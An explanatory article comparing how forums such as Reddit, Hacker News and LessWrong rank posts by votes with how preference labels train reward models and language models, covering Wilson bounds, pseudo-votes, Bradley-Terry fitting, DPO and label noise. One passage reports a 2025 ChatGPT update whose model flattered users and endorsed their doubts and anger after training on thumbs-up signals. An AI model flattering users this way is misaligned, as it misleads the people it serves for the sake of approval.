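# Community vote ranking and the aggregation of human feedback for training AI models

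## How votes rank posts and how preference labels train a model

Community vote ranking orders posts, comments or answers on a website by readers' votes. On Reddit, Hacker News and Stack Exchange, readers vote items up or (on some sites) down, software turns the votes into a score, and items with better scores appear nearer the top of the page. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict such choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model rates highly.

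Community vote ranking and training on preference labels developed separately, but both reduce many people's opinions to one number per item and use that number to make decisions. Both also have to deal with scarce opinions, careless or dishonest ones, and disagreement among honest people. A remedy that works for one may not work for the other, because their mechanics differ more than these similarities suggest.

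### From a vote to a place on the page

Reddit counted over 121 million daily users in the last quarter of 2025. Users submit links, pictures and text to communities organized by topic, called subreddits, where any logged-in user can vote. According to Reddit's 2024 annual report, every post starts with one upvote, whoever wrote it, and has to earn its visibility.

The site subtracts downvotes from upvotes, which gives the post's net votes. Sorting on net votes alone would keep last year's favourites at the top for good, so the formula also charges a post for its age. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, wrote out the "hot" score by which Reddit then ordered posts inside a subreddit:

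hot score = log(upvotes − downvotes) − (age in minutes) / 750

The logarithm makes early votes count far more than later ones. With a base-10 logarithm, going from 10 net votes to 100 raises a post's score as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Each tenfold increase offsets 12.5 hours of age, so a post with 100 net votes ties with one that has 10 and was posted 12.5 hours later.

Hacker News, a site for programming and technology news, lets readers upvote stories but not downvote them, and uses a different curve:

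score = (upvotes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

The penalties are unpublished adjustments for certain kinds of story, and according to Stoddard, they seldom matter much. Without penalties, a story with 3 upvotes after half an hour has the same score as a ten-hour-old story with about 69 upvotes.

The next reader sees the list in its new order, with the current score beside each item, and may vote in turn. This creates a feedback loop in which votes set rank, rank sets exposure (how many people see an item and can vote on it), and exposure brings more votes. Readers rarely choose a different order. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) recorded a year of clicks from 309 Reddit users who had installed a browser extension, and found that these users changed the sort order in only 3% of page loads.

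Voting is also rare, with about half of the participants voting in less than 1% of their interactions with the site. Of the 41,540 posts that received votes in the study, 73% got them from people who had opened neither the content nor the comments. The participants were volunteers, and some posts amount to little more than their headline, so this is weak evidence of carelessness, but it does mean that Reddit users often vote on a post based on its title in a list.

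Reddit has since stopped using the formula for the "Best" order of its home feed, which mixes posts from many subreddits. That order used to depend on votes, the age of posts and the time a user spent in each community. Social Media Today quoted the company's announcement that machine learning would now predict what each person would enjoy, using that person's votes, subscriptions, posts and comments. The other sort orders kept their rules. In its 2024 annual report, Reddit said it had retrained the home feed's ranking on more data, and it reported 30% more "Good Visits" than a year earlier. A good visit is one in which someone spends more than 30 seconds on a post. Like a reward model, this kind of feed predicts a reaction before anyone has had it.

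### From a preference label to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that has learned to continue text and then, from example answers, to follow instructions. A developer gives it a prompt, has it write two or more answers, and shows them to a labeller, who picks the best one. A preference label is one person's recorded choice between two answers to the same prompt.

Labellers often give a finer judgement than the training uses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert current to 2026, describes an early Anthropic interface with an eight-point scale, running from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. Anthropic's researchers then reduced the scale to a plain A or B. Lambert also points out that the preferred answer only has to be better than the other, so even when both are wrong, the label still carries information about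 which is less wrong.

Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which some papers call a preference model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs the score at the end of the answer.

Labels contain only winners and losers, so something has to connect choices to scores. The standard bridge dates from 1952 and carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives it from the idea that each answer has a positive strength p, and that people choose A over B with probability

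P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A neural network can output any number, positive or negative, so write each strength as p = exp(r), where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) then gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ, of the difference between the scores. With a difference of 1 it comes to 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731, so A has about a 73% chance of being preferred. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. Because only the difference matters, scores of 8 and 7 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0. A reward of 8 therefore means nothing on its own, whereas 8 net votes means that a post received 8 more upvotes than downvotes.

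Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices people made look probable under the formula. For each label the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) = log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

If the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chose A and 1.31 when the labeller chose B. In the second case, training shifts the scores in B's favour. If a hundred people judged the same pair and 73 chose A, the total loss would be lowest with A ahead by ln(73/27), or about 0.99, so the fitted scores would reproduce the split. This assumes that one set of underlying scores applies to everybody and that disagreement is noise around it. Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation, not a law of nature.

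The last step trains the policy, which is the language model that will answer users. It writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds it near its starting point. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the quantity to maximise as

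average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting model)

Here KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the weight of the reward relative to this divergence. In the ideal case, the policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

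Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely before training, whose rewards differ by 1. At β = 1, the trained policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, which matches the share of labellers who preferred it. At β = 5, it gives that answer 99.3% of the time, so the answer that 27% of labellers preferred almost disappears. A forum with the same split would still show the less popular post, just below the other one.

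### Who gives the feedback now

Professional labellers still produce the preference datasets behind the best-known models. In Lambert's account of buying this data, a developer and a data company agree on detailed instructions, and the labels then arrive in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a small contract of around $500,000. Developers discard much of the first batches. They also prefer labels on answers from the model in training or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own writing style. Old labels therefore become somewhat less useful as the model changes, and developers buy new ones.

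Users are a second source of feedback. Chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and sometimes show two answers and ask which is better. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added thumbs data from ChatGPT as a reward signal in an April 2025 update. It also consults thumbs and side-by-side choices when it tests a new model on a small share of users before launch.

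Visitors to public comparison sites, chiefly Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), read answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert puts Arena's annualised revenue at about $100 million in 2026, some eight months after it began selling such tests to companies.

Human choices nevertheless guide less of the training than they once did. Where software can check an answer, such as a mathematical result or a program that must pass tests, the result of the check can serve as the reward. Software can also generate preference labels. In one method, a model is given the same question twice, once with an added instruction such as "respond in all lowercase" and once without, and the answer that follows the instruction is labeled as preferred. Language models produce many other labels, though Lambert could not establish the proportion of these to human labels for the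 latest systems. Preferences are still used for questions that have no right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

Developers then combine the reward signals. OpenAI says its signals must cover several things, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals affect how the finished model behaves. Other signals may therefore reduce the effect of a fault in human feedback, or the fault may influence the model because a signal that would have countered it was given less weight.

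### Where the two systems differ

A forum's vote formula scores only the items people voted on. A reward model is useful only because it can also score answers nobody has rated, including every answer the policy writes during training. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generalization involved: from rated answers to new ones, from a curated set of prompts to whatever people will ask, and from the sampled labellers to a wider population of users. A bias shared by labellers, such as a preference for long answers, can therefore raise the reward of every long answer the policy writes, whereas a few careless votes on a forum distort the score of one post. Forum votes can also be used to train reward models, as in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which used pairs of forum answers with different net votes.

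Forum users also choose what to vote on, and most don't vote at all. Stoddard points out that an article with 5 votes may have had 5 viewers or 500, so the count alone doesn't show whether few people saw it or many saw it and found it dull. Paid labellers must judge each pair they are given, so the developer knows how many people judged it. Model training doesn't always have this advantage, because thumbs ratings in a chat product come only from users who choose to give them, which makes them much more like forum votes than paid labels.

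Mistakes last longer in a trained model than in a forum's rankings. A forum can delete fraudulent votes and re-sort the page at once, and the age term soon moves a wrongly promoted post down anyway, though the posts it displaced do not regain the readers they lost. A reward has no age term, and once the policy has trained on it, the effect of a bad label is spread through the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and nobody can subtract it.

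OpenAI had to repair its model after an update in April 2025. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday could see that the model was flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, which reduced the worst of this behavior. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the thumbs signal, had each looked beneficial but had caused the problem in combination, and the rollback removed them all.

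Finally, forum votes are public and arrive one after another. Reddit keeps each person's vote anonymous but shows the running total, so later voters can tell roughly what earlier voters thought. This exposes them to herding, in which the votes people can see sway the votes they cast. Labellers are shielded from it because they ordinarily see the prompt, the answers and their instructions, but not one another's choices. Their labels are also harder for outsiders to inspect. Anyone can check a forum's scores and object to its ranking, but as of 2026 Lambert knew of no open model whose makers had published all their human preference data and explained how they collected it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) had similarly criticised the handling of reward models, which developers had historically neither released nor rigorously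 evaluated.

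## Ranking items that have only a few votes

Most items on a large voting site get very few votes. Mills's Lancaster University thesis on Reddit used the site's voting records for March 2009, when users submitted 352,902 posts. Almost half of them (47.5%) never received a vote beyond the automatic one, while 7.8% of the posts collected 80% of all votes. In the busiest subreddit, roughly 70% of posts got no further votes. Readers no doubt saw some of these posts and ignored them, but Mills thought it more likely that many had never been seen. A ranking formula therefore has to compare items judged by two people with items judged by thousands.

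### Two scores that misrank

Evan Miller's *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (2009) uses hypothetical items to show how ranking by net votes can go wrong. An item with 600 upvotes and 400 downvotes has 60% approval and 200 net votes. It ranks below an item with 5,500 upvotes and 4,500 downvotes, which has only 55% approval but 1,000 net votes. Net votes depend on the size of the audience as well as how much the audience liked the item.

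Dividing upvotes by total votes removes the effect of audience size but can rank items with very few votes too high. An item with 2 upvotes and no downvotes scores 100% and beats one with 100 upvotes and a single downvote, which scores 99%. Someone could therefore get a perfect score with upvotes from just two friends. Miller named Urban Dictionary as a site that sorted by net votes and Amazon as one that sorted by the plain average.

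### The Wilson lower bound

Suppose that each item has a true share of upvotes, the share it would get if everybody voted. The votes so far are a sample from which to estimate it. In 1927 Edwin B. Wilson worked out a range that should contain the true share, given the sample. Miller proposed sorting items by the bottom of that range, which is a lower confidence bound: a cautious estimate that the true value is unlikely to fall below. In full it reads

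lower bound = [p + z²/(2n) − z × √((p(1 − p) + z²/(4n)) / n)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of votes, p is the share that are upvotes, and z sets how cautious the ranking is, with 1.96 giving a 95% range.

The square root measures how far the sample could be off by chance. The p(1 − p) term is largest when voters split evenly, and dividing by n shrinks the square root as votes come in. When all the votes agree, p(1 − p) is zero, so without the extra z²/(4n) the range would have zero width even after a single upvote. The two remaining terms, z²/(2n) in the numerator and z²/n in the denominator, pull the middle of the range towards one half, as if 1.92 imaginary upvotes and 1.92 imaginary downvotes had been added before calculating the share of upvotes.

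For an item with 1 upvote and no downvotes, p and n are both 1. The top of the fraction is 1 + 1.921 − 1.921 = 1 and the bottom is 1 + 3.842 = 4.842, so the bound is 0.21. With 10 upvotes and 1 downvote, the bound is (0.909 + 0.175 − 0.244) / 1.349, or 0.62. With 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, it is (0.667 + 0.032 − 0.124) / 1.064, or 0.54. The item with 11 votes therefore ranks above the one with 60, and the item with a single vote ranks last.

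The bound also ranks Miller's pairs correctly. In the first pair, the item with 60% approval scores 0.57 and the one with more votes scores 0.54. In the second, the item with 100 upvotes and 1 downvote scores 0.95 and the one with 2 upvotes scores 0.34.

Miller described the result as a share that the item has a 95% chance of reaching. With z at 1.96, the chance should be about 97.5%, because a 95% range leaves 2.5% at each end and only the lower end is below the bound.

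### Reddit's "best" sort

Miller had devised the method for a website that generated jokes in the style of "Chuck Norris facts", but Reddit made it famous. In October 2009 Reddit introduced a new default order for comments, called "best", and Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic xkcd, explained it in a guest post on the company's blog. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders*, published the same month, quoted the explanation. The examples with 1, 11 and 60 votes are Munroe's. Munroe reasoned that a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote could go above one with 40 and 20, because by the time it had 40 upvotes it would almost certainly have fewer than 20 downvotes. If the software ranked a comment too high, more people would see it and their votes would soon correct the mistake. Munroe promised that "good comments will jump quickly to the top and stay there".

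Munroe's post gave the error rate as 5%, but Reddit's published source code used a less cautious setting. *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)* (amix, 2016) rewrites the relevant file and keeps its z value of 1.2816. That value corresponds to an 80% range, so the true share should fall below the bound about one time in ten. Munroe's three examples then score 0.38, 0.74 and 0.59, which leaves their order unchanged. A new comment, which starts with one automatic upvote, begins at 0.38 instead of 0.21, closer to the comments ranked above it.

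Reddit did not extend the method to posts. As Mills noted, the "hot" formula uses net votes, so a post with 100 upvotes and 90 downvotes ranks the same as one of the same age with 10 upvotes and no downvotes. In *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, Miller derived a similar formula from the chance that a reader likes a post minus the chance that the reader dislikes it. Before any discount for age, the score is (U − D) / (U + D + 2), where U and D are the upvotes and downvotes. The post with 190 votes scores 0.05 and the post with 10 scores 0.83, because this formula divides by the total number of votes plus two, and Reddit's does not.

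LessWrong, a discussion forum whose software grew out of Reddit's, adopted the "best" sort in 2012, again for comments only. The post *New "Best" comment sorting system* announced the change, which made "best" the default for new users.

Mike Schiraldi of Reddit wrote to Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site, about the method in February 2009, but the company doubted that it would help much there. Few questions drew more than 30 answers, and each user could cast only 30 votes a day. Readers might also be confused to see an answer with a low number above one with a high number. Voters also lose some reputation when they downvote, so they cast fewer downvotes.

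The shortage of downvotes weakens the case for the formula most. If nobody downvotes, the Wilson bound for an item with n upvotes reduces to n / (n + z²), which rises with every upvote. Sorting by it then gives the same order as sorting by net votes, so the formula can improve on net votes only where people also downvote.

### Adding votes that nobody cast

A simpler way to handle small samples is to give every item some imaginary votes to start with. Statisticians call these pseudo-votes. They stand for a prior, meaning what one would expect of an item before seeing any real votes. With a imaginary upvotes and b imaginary downvotes, the score is

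(U + a) / (U + D + a + b)

An item without real votes scores a / (a + b), and the imaginary votes matter less and less as real ones arrive. Programmers often call this a Bayesian average, after the branch of statistics that starts from a prior and revises it with data. Munroe's examples come out like this under the different rules:

| Votes | Net votes | Plain average | Wilson, 95% | Wilson, Reddit's code | 1 up and 1 down added | 3 up and 3 down added |
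|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 up, 0 down | 1 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 10 up, 1 down | 9 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 40 up, 20 down | 20 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

With only one imaginary vote added each way, the item with a single upvote ranks slightly above the one with 60 votes, by 0.667 to 0.661. With three each way, it ranks last again. The more imaginary votes are added, the more real votes an item needs to rank highly.

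*How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula*, a post on LessWrong, argued that each site should work out its own a and b from its voting history. a / (a + b) should match the site's average share of upvotes, and a + b should be large if most items are similar in quality and small if most are either very good or very bad.

The post compares an item with 5 upvotes and no downvotes to one with 40 upvotes and 10 downvotes. On a site where 90% of votes are upvotes, a prior of 9 up and 1 down gives the item with 5 votes a score of 0.93 and the other 0.82. On a site where only 20% are upvotes, a prior of 2 up and 8 down gives them 0.47 and 0.70, which reverses the order. The reversal is sensible because five early upvotes are more likely to be luck on a site where most items do badly. The Wilson bound ranks the item with 50 votes first on both sites because it doesn't depend on the site.

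Other LessWrong users were less sure that the change mattered. One had ranked vendors by feedback using both the Wilson range and a Bayesian range with half a pseudo-vote added each way, and remembered that the results differed by at most about 10%. Another warned that badly chosen values of a and b could make the pseudo-vote method much worse than Wilson's, and wanted to see the methods compared on data before anyone switched.

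Miller (2012), in *Bayesian Average Ratings*, had also switched to a Bayesian approach, calling the earlier proposal "a hack". Miller's version is still cautious, like the lower bound, but bases its caution on L, the site owner's decision about how many times worse it is to rank an item too high than too low. The votes give a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each value of the item's true share is. The item's score is the value that the true share has a 1 / (1 + L) chance of falling below. At that value, the expected harm of raising the score slightly, which is L times the chance that the true share is lower, equals the expected benefit, which is the chance that it is higher.

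Miller suggested setting L to 5, which gives the true share a one-in-six chance of lying below the score. With that setting and one pseudo-vote each way, Munroe's examples score 0.41, 0.75 and 0.60, the same order as under Wilson. Only L makes the score cautious, so the site does not have to choose pseudo-votes as if it expected new items to be bad. Some methods for training language models apply similar caution to estimated rewards.

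The starting votes can also reflect other information about an item. In Miller's example, a site whose operators think a photograph is worth three upvotes can start illustrated items with three. Votes can lose weight as they age. With a half-life of one month, a vote counts for half after one month and a quarter after two.

Miller (2014), in *Ranking Items With Star Ratings*, extended the idea to scales of one to five stars. Each item starts with one imaginary rating at every level, and its score is the resulting average minus a margin for uncertainty:

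score = m − z × √((q − m²) / (N + K + 1))

N is the number of real ratings, and K is the number of levels. The average of the stars is m, and the average of their squares is q, both including the imaginary ratings. Miller set z at 1.65. With that value, an item with a single five-star rating has an m of 3.33 and a score of 2.40. An item with ten five-star and ten four-star ratings has an m of 4.20 and a score of 3.88.

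The margin is wider when raters disagree. Miller calculated that narrowing an item's average to a range half a star wide, at 90% confidence, takes at most about 31 ratings if everyone gives it five stars, about 81 if the ratings are spread evenly over the five levels, and about 168 if half the raters give it one star and half give it five.

### New items that never get votes

Munroe expected the "best" sort to correct its own mistakes. That works for a comment ranked too high, because many people see it and can vote it down. But a good comment near the bottom gets few readers and therefore few votes, so its low score may never change. Under the Wilson bound, which one LessWrong user described as "guilty until proven innocent", a comment with no upvotes scores zero whether it has one downvote or fifty.

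*A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job*, a 2019 analysis, plotted the score of a comment that 85% of voters like and estimated that it takes about 25 votes to get near its true level. That estimate is optimistic, because Reddit's setting gives such a comment a score of only 0.74 at 25 votes and 0.80 at 100. In a busy discussion, most late comments never get 25 votes.

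Mills had tested the sort on real discussions by recording new posts in the politics subreddit every half hour for four days in July 2012. Mills then examined the 46 posts that had drawn at least 50 direct replies, 6,652 replies in all. Early replies tended to finish near the top, but a reply's rank when Mills first recorded it, typically 16 minutes after posting, predicted its final rank even better than its timing did.

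The match between first and final rank doesn't prove much, since a sort that found the good comments within minutes would produce the same pattern. The effect of posting order is harder to attribute to quality, because there is no obvious reason the first twenty people to reply would write the best replies. Part of their advantage comes from their position on the page, whichever formula put them there.

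The formula could lift a late comment quickly once people voted for it, but few late comments received those votes. Mills followed one that had sunk to 72nd place, jumped to 10th after eight upvotes in a row, and finished 4th. Across the whole sample, 170 replies rose by more than 100 places and 216 fell by more than 100.

Another weakness, which more votes would not fix, is that Wilson's range assumes each vote is an independent draw from the same population, as in a well-run opinion poll. Forum users decide for themselves whether to vote, and one user in the LessWrong discussion admitted to voting according to the current total. If mainly the author's fans vote on a comment, a thousand votes will produce a narrow range around the wrong number.

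The calculation leaves out people who don't vote. Miller observed in 2009 that many people who find something mediocre won't bother to rate it. It might therefore be better to rank a "top rated" list by upvotes per view than by upvotes per vote.

### Showing uncertain items on purpose

The usual way to address the problem of unseen items is exploration, which means placing some items of uncertain quality prominently to find out how good they are. Mathematicians study the trade-off as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Playing the machine that has paid best so far earns money now, but the gambler can only find a better one by trying the others.

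*Reddit's "best" comment scoring algorithm as a multi-armed bandit task* (2013) modelled comment ranking as a gambler choosing among 100 machines, one of which paid out 90% of the time and the rest 10%. A gambler who always chose the machine with the highest lower bound soon settled permanently on one of the 99 bad ones. Under the Wilson formula, a bad machine that pays out once has a bound above zero from then on, while an untried machine stays at zero, so the gambler never tries it. The paper acknowledged that the problem is less serious on a comment page because readers see a list instead of a single item.

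One remedy is to add the margin for uncertainty instead of subtracting it, so that untried items go to the top. The author preferred another method, Thompson sampling. Each time somebody opens the page, the software draws a random number for every comment from a beta distribution of its plausible true upvote share, with one pseudo-vote each way, and sorts the comments by these numbers. For a comment with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, the distribution is narrow, and nearly all draws fall between 0.54 and 0.78. The distribution is wide for a comment with one upvote, which would appear above the 60-vote comment on about 56% of page loads and above the one with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote on about 27%.

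People who commented on the proposal worried that the order would change at every visit, and that readers who saw a poor comment at the top might leave before reaching a good one. The author replied that two or three votes are usually enough to rank a comment roughly correctly, and that a fixed rule must put all new comments either at the top, where they annoy people, or at the bottom, where nobody votes on them.

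The worry is reasonable for large discussions, though. In a thread with 200 comments that have one upvote each, about 38 would draw a number above 0.9 on each page load and push proven comments down. A stronger prior would reduce this, and the author suggested adjusting the prior if new comments appeared too often.

*Comment ranking algorithms* (2020) tested several formulas on simulated readers. In each run, 240 visitors arrived over 24 hours. One in ten wrote a comment, and the others read from the top and voted. A tenth of the comments were great, a tenth were bad, and the rest were mediocre. Readers had a 50% chance of leaving after a downvote, 15% after passing over a comment, and none after an upvote. The measure of success was the average number of upvotes per visitor.

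| Ranking rule | Upvotes per visitor |
|---|---|
| True chance of an upvote (known only in a simulation) | 0.978 |
| Pseudo-votes with a boost for new comments | 0.916 |
| Hacker News formula | 0.899 |
| 3 up and 3 down added | 0.878 |
| Net votes | 0.848 |
| Reddit's "best" | 0.836 |
| Upvotes minus downvotes, divided by all votes | 0.813 |
| Random order | 0.607 |

Reddit's formula did slightly worse than the net votes it was meant to improve on. The best practical rule started each new comment with seven imaginary upvotes and withdrew them as it aged, while the divisor grew with the hours:

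score = (U − D + 7/(h + 1)) / (7 + h)

Here h is the comment's age in hours. A new comment starts at 1.0 and drops to 0.04 after ten hours if nobody votes on it, so every comment gets a short period near the top. The author guessed the simulated readers' habits, and voters in the simulation ignored the scores they saw, so the exact gaps mean little. The conclusions stayed basically the same when the author changed some settings, such as the ratio of writers to voters.

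Favouring recent items in a ranking formula is a rough form of exploration that needs no random draws. The developers of Lemmy, open-source software for running Reddit-like communities, rejected the Wilson method that Reddit uses to sort comments. They call it "inadequate" in their documentation because it ignores time and leaves newer comments at the bottom.

Some communities have gone further and shuffled comments. According to *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job*, the subreddit r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their conduct, tried "contest mode" on all new posts and found that discussion improved. Contest mode puts comments in random order but also hides scores, so we can't tell from the trial which of the two helped.

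Vespa's *Serving article comments using reinforcement learning of a neural net* describes a team that used Vespa, a search and ranking engine, to order the comments under news articles with a neural network. To explore alternatives to the network's ranking, the software deliberately altered the order on each request. It recorded what it had shown and signs of interest, such as how long people stayed. The team retrained the network on the new records every hour.

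## Training a reward model on one label per comparison

A plain average ranks a post with one upvote and no downvotes too high because its approval is 100%. The problem is worse when two answers have only one preference label between them. If that label favours answer A over answer B, the Bradley-Terry model fits the data best when A is certain to win, and the logistic function gives a probability of 1 only when A's score is infinitely far above B's. This situation is common, since *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes one label per pair as a standard assumption of RLHF.

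The loss for a label favouring A shrinks as A's score rises relative to B's. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when A is 3 points ahead and 0.007 when A is 5 points ahead. Increasing the difference always lowers the loss further, though never to zero. If four people judge the pair and three choose A, the loss for the one label favouring B grows with the difference, so the total loss is lowest at a difference of ln 3, or about 1.10.

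*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example of the harm this can do. Of three possible answers, the first is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. Labellers compare the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. The first answer has a 73% chance of winning that single comparison, and if it does, the fit puts it infinitely far above the third. In the other 27% of cases, the third answer wins and gets the highest score. A policy trained on these scores with no penalty for moving away from its starting point then always gives the third answer, which is worth 0, despite the 1,000 labels on the other pair.

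### What keeps the scores finite

In that example, training can adjust each answer's score independently. A reward model computes every score from the same set of weights, so it can't raise one answer's score without also changing the scores of similar answers, and the labels on those answers limit the change. Each label also has less effect as the difference between the two scores grows. At a difference of 3, the effect is about a tenth as strong as at 0.

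Developers also stop training early. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, and the loss on unseen pairs began to rise after one or two passes through the data. They also analyzed the simple case where each answer has its own score. If all scores start equal, after one training step the difference between two answers' scores is proportional to the difference in their wins minus losses.

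Wins minus losses is the same calculation as net votes. It stops an answer with a single win from getting a very high score, but it favours answers that appear in many comparisons, just as net votes favour posts with large audiences. This matters less in training than on a forum, since developers decide how often labellers see each answer. A real training run takes many steps, so the result is only a rough guide to what early stopping does.

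Another restraint is regularisation, which adds a penalty for extreme values to the loss. It works much like the pseudo-votes that some sites add to new items. The table shows the fitted difference between A and B under several rules, including one that adds one imaginary label in each direction and one that adds a penalty of half the squared difference.

| Labels for A and B | Plain fit | One imaginary label each way | Penalty on the difference | Wins minus losses for A |
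|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | infinite | 0.69 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 2 |
| 75 and 25 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 50 |

The restraints almost entirely determine the result when there is only one label, but hardly change it when there are a hundred. Developers usually penalise the size of the model's weights instead of the difference, so the effect on any one pair is harder to calculate.

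Information about the labellers can also help when each question has few labels. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) presents a dataset of mental-health questions labelled by clinicians, and uses a Bradley-Terry model with extra parameters for each clinician. These parameters are estimated from the clinician's labels across all the questions, which reduces the risk of overfitting to the few labels on one question.

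Soft labels avoid the problem by replacing "A won" with a probability below 1. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that an ordinary label sets a target of 100% even when the labeller only slightly preferred A. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for labellers who also report how much better the chosen answer is, with targets of 95% for "significantly better", 85% for "better", 75% for "slightly better" and 65% for "negligibly better". The best-fitting reward differences are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, which are finite even with a single label.

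Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these percentages by intuition. Their method learns the boundaries between levels of preference from the data. They prove that the scores and boundaries can grow without limit once the model places every training example at the right level, so the method still needs regularisation.

Zhu and colleagues take soft labels from the reward model itself. After each pass through the data, their method replaces every label with a weighted average of its old value and the model's current prediction. In their language-model experiments the prediction had a weight of 0.7, so if the model gave the winner a 60% chance, a label of 1 became 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. When labellers have compared two answers many times, the scores settle before the labels have moved far. With only one or two comparisons, the label drifts towards one half before the scores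 settle, and the scores stay close together.

With this method, the loss on unseen pairs kept falling past the point where ordinary training started to overfit. Policies trained on the smoothed reward models also kept improving, while policies trained on the ordinary ones got worse after a few thousand steps. A larger reward model both generated the labels and scored the policies' answers, so the experiment didn't measure how people would rate them.

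### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the policy on the labels directly. In place of a score, it uses the logarithm of how much more likely the policy is to give an answer than the starting model was:

loss = −log σ(τ × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

Here π is the policy's probability for an answer and π₀ is the starting model's. The constant τ is meant to keep the policy close to the starting model, with larger values keeping it closer.

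Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that τ loses its effect when labels are few. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. Three labels will all favour A about 51% of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. When labels are unanimous, the loss is lowest when the difference in brackets is infinite, which requires the policy to give the rejected answer a probability of zero, for any positive value of τ. RLHF with a reward model has the same flaw in principle, but in practice the reward model underfits, so its scores stay finite and the penalty for moving away from the starting model still has an effect. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

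Their remedy, called IPO, replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one that has a finite target. If two answers, A and B, are equally likely at the start and everybody prefers A, then at τ = 1 DPO's best policy gives A 100% of the time and IPO's gives it 62% of the time. Lowering τ to 0.1 lets the policy move further from its starting point and raises IPO's figure to 99.3%.

Later work has concentrated on incorrect labels. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) states that preference datasets may contain more than 20% noisy labels. It looks for training methods with a "redescending" property, which means that a label loses its influence if it contradicts the model strongly enough. Other methods correct the loss for an estimated rate of flipped labels. Wu objects that all these methods assume that errors follow a pattern developers can identify.

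### Why random errors do less damage than on a forum

Suppose that 20% of labels, at random, record the opposite of what the labeller preferred. If 80% of people prefer A, the share of labels favouring A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The fitted difference drops from ln(80/20), or 1.39, to ln(68/32), or 0.75, but A stays ahead. In general, with a flip rate of e and a true share of p,

share of labels for A = 1/2 + (1 − 2e) × (p − 1/2)

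If the flip rate e is below one half, the answer most people prefer is still expected to get most of the labels. Flips shrink large differences in reward the most. At a flip rate of 20%, a true share of 99% becomes 79%, which reduces the fitted difference from 4.60 to 1.35. For two closely matched answers, detecting the same preference takes about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many at the same flip rate.

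This arithmetic also applies to forum votes, so random mistakes won't reverse the order of two posts with thousands of votes each. But most posts have very few votes, and one mistaken vote can decide the rank of a post with three. A reward model, by contrast, uses all of its pairs together to learn what good answers have in common. Random errors on different prompts push its weights in different directions and largely cancel out.

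Experiments in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) support this. Noise changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, but the curve that described the results with clean labels still fit the results with noisy labels, though slightly less closely. The paper suggests that more samples are needed before the noise averages out.

Wu randomly swapped some of the chosen and rejected answers in a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, then trained a small and a larger reward model on the result. The average difference in score between chosen and rejected answers halved with 16% of labels swapped for the small model and 33% for the larger one. With 10% swapped, the models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by less than one percentage point. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since the differences shrink but the order of the answers stays the same.

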